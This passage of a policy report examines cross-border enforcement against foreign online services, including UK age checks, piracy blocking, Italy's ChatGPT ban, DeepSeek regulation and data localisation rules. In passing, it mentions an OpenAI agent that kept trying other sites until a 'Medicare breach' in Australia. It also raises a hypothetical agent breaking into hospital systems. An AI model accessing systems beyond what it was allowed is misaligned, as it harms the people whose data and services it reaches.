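Ofcom's remaining tool against a company with nothing in the UK is a "business disruption measure", a court order that makes third parties, such as internet providers, cut off a service. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that the court can grant one only while the service is still breaking its duties. A company can therefore geoblock the UK, leave its fine unpaid and face no block. Griffiths suggests that Parliament allow blocking for unpaid fines alone. Another suggestion is to confirm that one order can cover copies of a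 site at new addresses without a return to court.

UK users are more likely to face age checks on popular pornography sites than on smaller ones. As of June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular sites in the UK had age checks, including all of the top ten, and ten more restricted access from the UK. No more than about a quarter of sites with less traffic had checks. Ofcom worked from a list of roughly 21,000 adult sites, and the top 100 attract only a little over a fifth of British visitors.

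Some users moved to sites without checks. Daily visits to sites that introduced checks in July 2025 fell sharply, while 10 of 17 sites without checks gained visitors, in one case from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling because sites without them have climbed into the ranking. These figures are estimates by the traffic firm Similarweb, which misses some visits made through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

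Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. The other half visited 121 sites with no barrier. Most visits lasted under ten seconds, which suggests that children were moving from site to site looking for one that would let them in. Search engines often helped children find unprotected sites, which made up a third of first-page results on Google and just over half on Bing in Ofcom's test searches. The Act gives search engines a weaker duty than it gives the sites.

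VPNs mattered less than early headlines implied, and switching to another site was easier than hiding one's location. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million when age checks began, then fell to 900,000 by November 2025, according to the UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online*. Nobody could tell how many were children. In an Ofcom survey, 5% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN to get around an age limit in the past six months, though others may have done so without admitting it.

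### Blocking piracy sites

British copyright owners, such as film studios and record labels, can bypass the foreign operator of an infringing site by asking the High Court to order internet providers to block it. Providers must comply with these orders. The largest providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in late 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied all three rounds, using browsing records from a panel of British internet users. They compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had not, before and after each block. If a block changed people's behaviour, the heaviest users of the blocked sites should have changed the most.

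Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services, because its users went to other piracy sites or to VPNs. After 19 sites were blocked in 2013, their former users increased their visits to paid legal streaming services by 12% on average. The increase was 3.5% for the lightest users of the blocked sites and 23.6% for the heaviest, as expected if the blocks caused it. After the 2014 blocks, visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, visits to unblocked piracy sites did not rise, and total piracy among affected users fell by 22%.

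The research centre behind the study received funding from the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios and favours blocking. The design is still sound, and the result for The Pirate Bay did not support the funder's position. The studies cover only a few months around each round of blocking, so they don't show whether piracy recovered once new sites appeared. They also concern a product with a good legal substitute, since people who couldn't find a film on a pirate site could watch one on Netflix.

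### What separates success from failure

| Regime | Few large sellers? | Assets in reach? | Must gatekeepers help? | Do sellers want the market? | Do users accept the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU VAT | A few bring in much of the money | Often | Yes, app stores | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch gambling | No | Licensed firms only | Partly | Yes, licensed or not | Heavy gamblers often don't |
| Clearview in Europe | One company | No | No | No | It has no local users |
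| UK age checks | Only at the top | Rarely | Only by court order | Large sites do | Many don't |
| UK piracy blocks | No | No | Yes, internet providers | Yes | Some do, if the legal choice is easy |

Five cases can't prove which condition matters most, because several change from one row to the next. Comparisons within a single regime are more informative, since the law and the regulator stay the same.

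Large pornography sites adopted age checks far more often than small ones under the same Act. The large sites have more UK revenue at stake and can better afford the checks. Local assets probably also affect compliance, but few of the pornography sites have any, so the wish to keep British visitors must explain much of the difference. Clearview is the clearest test of enforcement without that incentive, because it had no European customers to lose, and European regulators got nothing from it.

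A company's local assets matter most when it refuses to comply. If it has none, the regulator needs the courts of the company's home country, which may be hostile, as in the United States and Malta. The regulator can instead act through gatekeepers such as internet providers and banks. Piracy blocking worked without the site operators' cooperation because internet providers had to comply and courts ordered many sites blocked together. US payment rules also bound gatekeepers, but banks had to identify forbidden payments by a label that the gambling company could falsify, which is harder than blocking a list of addresses.

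How much a rule can require depends on users' attitude to it. VAT leaves the customer with the same service at a higher price. Dutch deposit limits stop heavy gamblers from depositing as much as they want, and British age checks ask visitors to pornography sites for a face scan or an identity document that they may not want the site to have. In both cases, users could easily find an unregulated competitor.

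### Which conditions hold for AI agents

An AI agent sold to residents resembles the subscriptions on which states already collect VAT. A few companies make the strongest models, and they want European, British and Asian customers. Several have subsidiaries abroad from which a local regulator could collect a fine, and their sales pass through app stores and card networks. A state can reasonably expect these companies to respond to its letters, even if they challenge its demands in court, as Meta and TikTok did.

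Like the pornography market, the market for AI agents also includes many small sellers with no office or assets where their customers live. Some would geoblock a country rather than follow its rules, and others would ignore the rules. Large providers can also reject a jurisdiction's rules, as DeepSeek did when it denied that EU law applied to it. Unlike pornography sites, many small agent sellers depend on a large model maker that could cut them off, which helps regulators. Sellers using open-weight models have no such supplier.

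The conditions are mostly not met when a foreign user sends a foreign agent to a domestic website. Like Clearview, the provider may have no customers in the country, and no app store or local bank handles the user's subscription. Enforcement then depends mainly on the website, if it can recognise the agent. The Medicare breach is an intermediate case, because OpenAI was not selling that agent but does sell ChatGPT in Australia and has that business to protect.

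States can also tolerate more evasion of some rules than of others. If a tenth of foreign sellers avoid VAT, the state loses roughly a tenth of the revenue, or less if the evaders are small. A gambling regulator that channels 85% of play to licensed operators has protected most players. But if one AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the good behaviour of a thousand others does not reduce the damage. Rules on privacy notices, record-keeping or tax can therefore succeed with the partial compliance that these older regimes achieved, while rules against rare and serious harm need closer to full compliance.

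Users will accept some rules on agents more readily than others. Few people will change provider because an agent has to disclose that it is an AI. Auditors, contracts and insurers also discourage companies from using unlawful suppliers, so a rule on hiring agents should hold better than one on private use. A rule that makes an agent refuse tasks, or ask for identity papers before starting, is likely to send users looking for alternatives, as the age checks did. Users may not even have to search, since an agent that fails at one site can try another by itself, as OpenAI's did before the Medicare breach.

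## What happened when countries blocked foreign AI services?

Since 2023, several governments have blocked a foreign AI service or barred their staff from using one, so there is now evidence on enforcement for AI as well as for gambling and pornography sites. Nearly all of these cases involve chatbots rather than agents. But companies sell both through the same websites, apps and accounts, so a country that can stop its residents from using a foreign chatbot can usually stop them from using the same company's agent.

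### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports, and on 30 March it issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), the regulator also objected to how little OpenAI told users, errors in the chatbot's answers, weak age checks and the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data.

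Italy's order applied to OpenAI rather than internet providers, and took effect as soon as the company received it. IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service, reported that OpenAI then blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. Italy would have struggled to collect a fine from a company that ran its service from California. OpenAI probably complied because it wanted to keep its Italian users and feared that other European regulators would follow Italy's example.

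On 11 April, the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of demands. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) set a deadline of 30 April. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and added an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with these changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

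The ban was less effective on the harder demands. The Garante had also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign in the Italian media, and later found that OpenAI had not run it properly. Whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on Italians' data was still unsettled when the service came back.

### What the ban cost Italian workers

Italy's ChatGPT ban came without warning and applied to only one country, so economists could measure how losing ChatGPT affected people's work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how users' work changed in Italy after the ban with how it changed over the same days in Austria and France.

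Their headline finding was that output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a programmer published a new release, or finished version, of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points against an average of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Fewer than a thousand of these were Italian, so the drop amounts to about two dozen missing release days. Broader measures, such as total activity, showed no significant change.

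The paper's main table contains sixteen estimates of the ban's effect, for different groups, measures and days. Only the 50% result is statistically significant. At a 5% threshold, about one in twenty such tests will look significant by chance, so one significant result in sixteen is weak evidence.

The evidence of evasion is somewhat better. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban. On a scale of 0 to 100, Italy's search index was 52 points above that estimate on the first working day after the ban began, and it averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's address, rose by about 9% through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, but barely changed through ordinary entry points. People were clearly looking for ways around the ban,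 but it is unknown how many reached ChatGPT.

In 2024, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. They measured a wide range of activity over four working days before and after the ban. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italian programmers closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other listed tasks). Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

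The two papers differ mainly because the second does not depend on a rare event in a small group. It also groups users by account age instead of employer. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT saved beginners time because the early 2023 version made coding mistakes they could not spot, but the researchers could not observe who had been using it.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find a loss in productivity. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%, and less experienced developers lost the most productivity. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software development moves through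 cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback that a study of a few days can miss. A four-month window is better suited to measuring lasting effects, but it gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the results.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian listed companies whose work was more and less exposed to generative AI. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the more exposed companies' shares returned about 9% less. A month without one chatbot could hardly reduce their value that much, so investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation. Other news about AI companies that month may also explain part of the gap.

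The GitHub studies suggest that a short ban on one chatbot reduced programmers' output by anywhere from no measurable amount to several percent. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. A ban on all foreign coding agents would reduce output more, especially now that programmers give these agents whole tasks.

### What became of the €15 million fine

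The Garante continued its investigation after lifting the ban. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine for violations that included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to report the March 2023 breach. It also ordered a six-month information campaign across Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

A Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains the reasoning. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in one EU country answers mostly to that country's regulator for its cross-border activities, while a company with no EU establishment can face every national regulator at once. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, but in February 2024 the Irish regulator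 recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment. The Garante issued its fine nine months later.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before OpenAI moved. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under that opinion, a case passes to the new lead regulator if the company's main establishment changes before a final decision. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

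The Garante said in March that it would consider an appeal after reading the court's reasoning, which became public on 28 May. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the annulled decision was the only final one by a European privacy regulator about ChatGPT's launch. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), considers the outcome a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits.

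A foreign AI company can therefore change its regulator during a case by opening an office before the decision. An emergency ban is much harder to escape this way, because it takes effect within days. The Garante can still fine companies with no base in the EU. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI €158,000, partly for appointing its EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's news agency Radiocor.

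### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data in China. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU privacy law did not apply to it.

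The Garante found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still use the service. On 30 January, it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj do not report a fine or a network block to enforce it, and DeepSeek itself had chosen to remove the app.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, contacted DeepSeek in the same week. DeepSeek admitted that it had not considered Korean law when it launched worldwide. On 15 February, it withdrew its app from Korean stores at the regulator's suggestion, but existing users kept access. Inspectors found that DeepSeek had been sending the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to TikTok's owner ByteDance, without telling users or asking for their consent.

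DeepSeek then fixed the problems. It named a Korean representative in February, and in March it let users keep their prompts out of training and published a privacy policy in Korean. It also introduced age checks, and stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it disappeared. The regulator also required DeepSeek to delete the data it had already sent, and planned inspections at least twice a year.

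Christakis and Raj offer three reasons for the difference. The Korean regulator had a reputation for severity and had once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also gave it stronger powers to hold a foreign company's local entity responsible. Finally, DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how it weighed them. The company had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, and a dozen regulators were writing to it at once.

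The regulators also asked for different things, which may explain as much as their reputations do.

| Regulator | What it demanded | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Stop processing all Italian users' data | Denied that EU law applied; the ban was still in force a year later |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | Pause new downloads, then correct a list of faults | Complied, and resumed downloads after about ten weeks |
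| Greece, May 2025 | Appoint an EU representative | Appointed a firm in Vienna within a week |
| Berlin, May 2025 | Withdraw the app, stop sending data to China or otherwise comply | Did not comply |

The Greek order is the most informative because DeepSeek obeyed it, even though it came from an EU regulator in a smaller market than Italy. The order required one specific, easy step. Italy and Berlin asked the company either to stop serving their residents or to change where its data went, which is central to how it runs the service. South Korea asked for a lot, but it left existing users connected and gave DeepSeek a list of requirements it could work through.

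OpenAI faced an order similar to DeepSeek's from the Garante in 2023 and was back online in Italy in four weeks. But DeepSeek had little to gain from returning. Its chatbot was free, so Italian users brought in little or no money, and the company could grow elsewhere.

Appointing a representative does not bring DeepSeek under the one-stop shop, because a representative is not an establishment. The ruling that lifted OpenAI's fine therefore does not help DeepSeek against the Italian ban.

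### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

After DeepSeek ignored its request, the Berlin privacy regulator reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June 2025 as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform must examine the report and decide what to do, but it does not have to agree.

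Neither company removed the DeepSeek app, which was still in their German stores in January 2026. A platform that ignores such a notice risks liability mainly when the content is obviously illegal, such as a counterfeit listing. Whether DeepSeek broke the GDPR is a harder question. Christakis has challenged Berlin's main argument, that sending a prompt directly to a server in China counts as a "transfer" under EU law.

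Christakis and Raj also worry that such notices leave Apple and Google to decide whether apps comply with privacy law, and that an app could become illegal in one EU country and legal in another. Apple and Google may have been right to wait for a court or a regulator that could order them to act. British internet providers blocked piracy sites because the High Court ordered them to, and the Berlin regulator's notice had no comparable legal force.

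### Bans on government devices

Many more governments have banned DeepSeek on their own computers than nationwide. The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use the service "in any capacity". Four days later, the Pentagon began blocking it on its main unclassified network, after finding that staff had been using it for about two days. NASA, the House of Representatives' administrators and a series of US states followed. Australia, Taiwan, Belgium, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and several South Korean ministries also restricted it, and Denmark's parliament banned it from work devices.

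These bans are about espionage more than privacy. Chinese law can require companies to hand data to the authorities, and civil servants give chatbots information that foreign intelligence services would want. The governor of Virginia also cited security research that had found code in the DeepSeek app capable of sending login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the United States had barred. India's finance ministry told officials to avoid the American ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek on office computers.

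Some of these lists already include agents. In March 2025, Tennessee banned DeepSeek and Manus, one of the browsing agents in the flight-booking test. Manus was then a Chinese product.

Banning an AI service from government devices is the easiest border control to enforce, because the government owns the machines, runs the network and can discipline its staff. It doesn't need the provider's help or jurisdiction over the provider. Companies such as Toyota, Samsung and Telstra also introduced their own bans. But a device ban protects only data on official systems, and employees can still open the app on a private phone. It also doesn't stop foreign agents visiting government websites from outside, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

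### Did the restrictions keep DeepSeek out of the West?

Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christakis and Raj cite the figure as a sign that regulators' actions had no visible effect on the company's worldwide growth. But it counts downloads of model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, not users of the chatbot. Privacy regulators' orders against the app don't stop anyone from running a downloaded copy, so the figure is little evidence of whether the orders worked.

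Microsoft estimates published in January 2026 gave DeepSeek 89% of the chatbot market in China, more than half in Belarus (56%), and a little under half in Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). Its share was 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, and low in Europe and North America. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has to estimate usage in countries where it sells little.

Christakis and Raj conclude that the restrictions worked at least partly in the West, creating friction that kept DeepSeek's share down. The pattern fits that claim but would probably look much the same if no regulator had acted. Western users already had free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria, sanctions or company policies keep American services out, and some Chinese phones come with DeepSeek built in. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's high shares to restrictions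 on American services and to people being unable to afford paid ones.

The United States had no national ban on public use of DeepSeek, only bans on official devices and networks, yet DeepSeek's share there stayed low. This suggests that a public ban is not necessary to keep its share small. Warnings may still have mattered, because they gave employers a reason to forbid the service and users a reason to distrust it.

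A proper test would compare similar countries that acted differently. Italy banned DeepSeek, while Spain, with a similar income level and the same choice of rival chatbots, did not. If DeepSeek's share fell further in Italy than in Spain after January 2025, the ban probably had an effect. Researchers could also compare South Korea with Japan for the ten weeks when the app was missing from Korean stores. Christakis and Raj do not report the figures needed for either comparison.

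European enforcement may also have strengthened American companies and deepened Europe's dependence on American AI by keeping out DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. Europe gained no alternative of its own. If the ban worked, this harm is real, but it is negligible if Europeans were never going to use DeepSeek much.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Both countries blocked the service at the network level, whereas Italy's order relied on OpenAI to keep Italians out. The images visibly harmed people who had never used the chatbot, so avoiding it could not have protected them.

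The Guardian reported that people in both countries could still reach Grok. It is also built into the social network X, which neither country blocked, and a VPN or a change to a device's internet settings was enough to get around the block on Grok's own site.

Malaysia restored access to Grok after about two weeks and Indonesia after about three, once X had promised safeguards. The governments got this commitment quickly even though the blocks barely kept users out, which suggests that the publicity and the threat of losing X itself mattered more. Ofcom and other regulators were also investigating Grok's images in the same weeks, so the two countries were not the only source of pressure on X.

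### American powers over foreign technology

The US government has a stronger tool than any of these regulators, but it had not used it against DeepSeek by January 2026. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology or services from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if it finds an undue risk to national security. It does not have to show that the company broke a privacy law. In 2024, the department used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and from updating copies already in use.

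The American measures against DeepSeek that Christakis and Raj list are narrower. They cover official devices, networks and data, and leave the public free to use the chatbot. A bill introduced in February 2025 would remove DeepSeek from all federal agencies' systems without restricting private users, but it had not passed a year later.

In 2024, Congress passed a law that threatened app stores with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing TikTok while its Chinese parent company still owned it. When the law took effect in January 2025, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores. They restored it in February, after the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties. In June 2025, Berlin sent the two companies a notice about DeepSeek with no fine attached, and they kept the app in their stores.

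## Does keeping data in the country give it control over foreign AI?

Many regulators objected to DeepSeek because it kept users' data in China. Data localization laws address that problem in advance, and for every company, by requiring certain data to be stored or processed inside the country. Governments that adopt these laws want their own inspectors and courts to be able to reach the data, and often want to prevent foreign governments from doing so.

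### Four kinds of rule

Four kinds of rule on the location of data differ in how far they allow the use of a model abroad. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), an OECD paper, describes the British and Australian examples below.

| Rule | Example | Can a model abroad process the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy at home | Company accounts in the UK | Yes |
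| Store only at home | Payment data in India | Yes, if nobody keeps the data abroad |
| Process only at home | Identifiable records in Australia's national health record system, with exceptions for patients and doctors overseas | No |
| Transfer abroad only on conditions | Personal data in the EU | Yes, if the company meets the conditions |

The second and third rules affect AI very differently because inference can process data without leaving a lasting copy. Under a storage rule, a provider can run a model in another country, return an answer to a prompt and delete both, while a processing rule requires the computer that runs the model to be in the country.

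Conditions on exporting data can be as strict as a ban if few companies can meet them. Chapter V of the GDPR lets personal data leave the EU if the European Commission has found the destination's privacy protection adequate, or if the exporter provides safeguards, usually standard contract clauses. China requires a government security assessment before a company exports "important data", and it counts someone abroad opening a file stored in China as an export.

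### One credit application

Suppose a bank uses an agent to check a credit card application. The agent reads the applicant's documents, looks up the bank's policies, requests a credit report and recommends a decision. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a similar system they helped build for a US consumer credit product. Data could leave it at two points that the bank's older rule-based software lacked, the document store and the model endpoint (the address where a model receives requests). A bank abroad would have to watch at least five points.

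| Point | What can leave the country | How the bank can keep it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The applicant's details | Send only the fields the model needs, without names |
| Document store | Customer files and bank policies | Host the store in the country |
| Model endpoint | Everything in the prompt, and the answer | Use a model that runs in the country |
| Tool call | An identity number sent to a foreign credit bureau | Use domestic services, or block the call |
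| Log | A copy of all of the above, often sent to a monitoring company | Keep logs in the country |

Guda and colleagues focused on the prompt. Their software extracted a few fields from each document and replaced identifying details with tokens, while the list matching tokens to people stayed on the bank's systems. About four in five applications went through on the same day, whereas applications had previously taken two to three days. Staff handled the rest, partly because the model received only the chosen fields.

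They describe what reached the model as no longer personal data, but EU law may be stricter. The fields are still personal data for the bank, which holds the list. They may also be personal data for the model's provider if an employer, a salary and a postcode are enough to identify someone.

The study treats tool calls and logs as auditing issues, but data can also leave the country through both. At first, the agents' accounts had far more permissions than their tasks required, and nobody could match the log of a tool call to an applicant. A bank with such records can't show an inspector where a customer's data went. The fix was to send every tool call through one checkpoint that could refuse the call and recorded the case number.

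This bank could satisfy a copy rule by keeping its records in the country, and a storage rule by also making sure that the endpoint, the credit bureau and the monitoring company retained nothing abroad. A processing rule would force it to replace every foreign service in the chain. Some agents couldn't do their job under such a rule. For example, an agent can't book a flight on a foreign airline's website without sending the passenger's name there.

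### Local endpoints

Foreign providers can satisfy even a rule that requires data to be processed in the country by selling a local endpoint. The provider, or a cloud company that resells its model, puts a copy of the model in a data centre in the country and promises in the contract to handle the customer's requests there.

Buyers have to read the terms closely, because a promise to store data in a country may not cover inference. Microsoft, for example, has sold OpenAI's models in a regional version that runs in the place the customer chooses, and in a global version that keeps stored data there but may run inference elsewhere. A customer using the global version could therefore comply with a rule requiring local storage but break one requiring local processing.

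With a regional endpoint, the foreign company still writes the software, updates the model, decides who has administrator access, and can withdraw the service. The country gains a data center that its police can enter and a contract that its courts can enforce against whoever signed it.

### The CLOUD Act

In 2013, US investigators in a drugs case served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court had ruled on the case. A provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. Moving data to a server in Frankfurt therefore doesn't protect it from a US warrant if an American company can still retrieve it.

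The Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which fits hosted AI models well. But it doesn't give US officials free access to foreign data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) says that investigators can get the content of messages only if a judge finds probable cause of a specific crime, and that US courts must have jurisdiction over the company. It also lists France, Ireland, the UK and more than a dozen other countries that claim similar powers over data abroad. Although the paper is the US government's defense of its own law, the more than 60 countries that had joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime by 2019 must also be able to order companies on their territory to produce data the companies control.

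Buying from a European company doesn't always prevent American authorities from seeking the data. If the company has a US subsidiary, they can serve an order on the subsidiary for any data it controls, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2019) explains.

Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that in June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of legal affairs, told a French Senate committee he could not guarantee that data the company holds for French schools and town halls would never reach the US government. Microsoft says it would challenge a US demand for the data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* describes a "sovereign" cloud that Microsoft also sells, in which European staff control access and customers control the encryption. This encryption protects stored files better than data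 sent to an AI model, because the model needs readable text. Special hardware can hide that text from the operator if the customer can verify what the hardware is running.

A stronger solution is to put a local company in charge. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that foreign customers can put data beyond the exclusive reach of US law by changing how a cloud is managed. Microsoft tried this in Germany, where a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary acted as trustee and controlled access to customers' data. The service had fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary cloud. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018 and later closed it. A bank can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so there is no foreign provider to receive an order.

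Some governments now choose cloud suppliers partly by who owns them. Geist (2026) finds that in this year's US report on trade barriers, American officials criticise five countries, including Canada, for restricting government cloud contracts.

### Is typing into a foreign chatbot a "transfer"?

Chapter V applies only if there is a "transfer", which the GDPR doesn't define. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in 2023 set three conditions: an organisation that the GDPR covers must be handling the data, it must disclose them or make them available to another organisation, and the recipient must be outside the European Economic Area.

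On that definition, someone in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek's app makes no transfer, because a user who gives away their own data is not an exporter. The guidelines give the example of a woman in Italy who enters her address on the website of a clothing shop in Singapore. Berlin's notices to Apple and Google about DeepSeek were based on the opposite view, that such use does involve a transfer.

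If a prompt counts as a transfer, DeepSeek has to show that data in China is protected to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, and a better privacy notice wouldn't be enough. If it doesn't, regulators must prove another violation, such as poor security or the lack of a legal basis.

Berlin's reading avoids an odd result in which the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company must justify every disclosure to colleagues in Beijing, while a company that stays out of Europe and collects the same data directly has no such duty. But Chapter V's safeguards are mostly contracts between an exporter and an importer, and when a user sends data directly, there is no second company to sign one. The GDPR, including its security rules, also already applies to a foreign company that offers its service in the EU, so the user has some protection on paper. The Board's definition seems the better reading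 of the text, but it leaves regulators weakest against companies with no European office. The Board's guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still side with Berlin.

Regulators have a stronger case in two situations. When an employee of a German firm pastes customers' details into the chatbot for work, the firm is an exporter. And if DeepSeek passes European users' prompts to another Chinese company, as Korean inspectors found it had done with Korean users' prompts, DeepSeek becomes the exporter.

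### Russia, India and Ireland

Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia since September 2015. LinkedIn, which had about six million members there, never moved their data. A Moscow court ruled against it, and internet providers began blocking the site in November 2016. Russia lost the service without gaining access to the data.

Russia treated larger companies more mildly. In February 2020, a Moscow court fined Facebook and Twitter 4 million roubles each (about $63,000) for the same failure, and in 2021 the fines rose to 15 million and 17 million. Both networks stayed online until March 2022, when Russia blocked them after invading Ukraine, for reasons unrelated to data storage. The fines were far smaller than the cost of building a Russian data centre, which would also have given the security services a place to search.

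India did much better. In April 2018, its central bank gave payment companies six months to start storing payment data only in India, so that the bank would have "unfettered supervisory access". Companies could still process a payment abroad if they deleted the foreign copy within a day. In 2021 the bank barred American Express, Diners Club and then Mastercard from taking new Indian customers because they had not complied, though existing cards kept working. It lifted the ban on Diners Club after about six months, on Mastercard after eleven and on American Express after sixteen, once each satisfied the bank.

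India's central bank had two advantages over Russia's internet regulator. Card networks need its authorisation and Indian banks issue the cards, so it could stop new business without blocking anything. The companies could also meet its demand without exposing their customers to a hostile state. Like the Korean regulator with DeepSeek, it let existing users continue and allowed new business to resume after compliance.

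The Irish case against TikTok concerned access from abroad, under a rule of the fourth kind. TikTok had told the Irish privacy regulator, its lead regulator in the EU, that it kept Europeans' data on servers outside China. But staff in China could open the data remotely, and the regulator held that this access counted as a transfer. In May 2025, it fined TikTok €530 million. Of that, €485 million was for the transfers, because TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The regulator also gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. During the inquiry, TikTok admitted that some European data had been stored on servers in China.

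TikTok appealed, and an Irish court let the transfers continue in the meantime. The case is still a useful precedent for regulating AI, because using a European server does little to protect a provider whose engineers can read prompts from abroad. The regulator relied on TikTok's own account of where the data were, which was wrong for years.

### How many countries, and at what cost

Counts of these rules vary with the definition. Del Giovane and colleagues counted only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically, and found 96 in 40 countries by early 2023, about half of them adopted after 2015. Ferracane et al. used a broader definition in *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices*, which covered 146 countries in the same year. They found 141 sets of conditions on transfers, 106 requirements to process data locally, 44 to store a copy, and 18 to build or use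 local infrastructure. Only 15 countries had no rules on transfers. The World Bank's *Unlocking digital trade* reports that about half of 121 economies have some restriction, and that stricter kinds are more common in poorer economies.

The main estimate of the cost of data localization rules comes from *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, a 2025 study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization. If every country required local storage but let data flow freely, world GDP would change by less than 0.1%. The change is a fall in the study's summary but a rise of 0.04% in slides on the study by Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026). If every country also banned transfers in finance, telecoms and computing services, GDP would fall by about 0.5%. A ban across all sectors would reduce it by about 4.5%.

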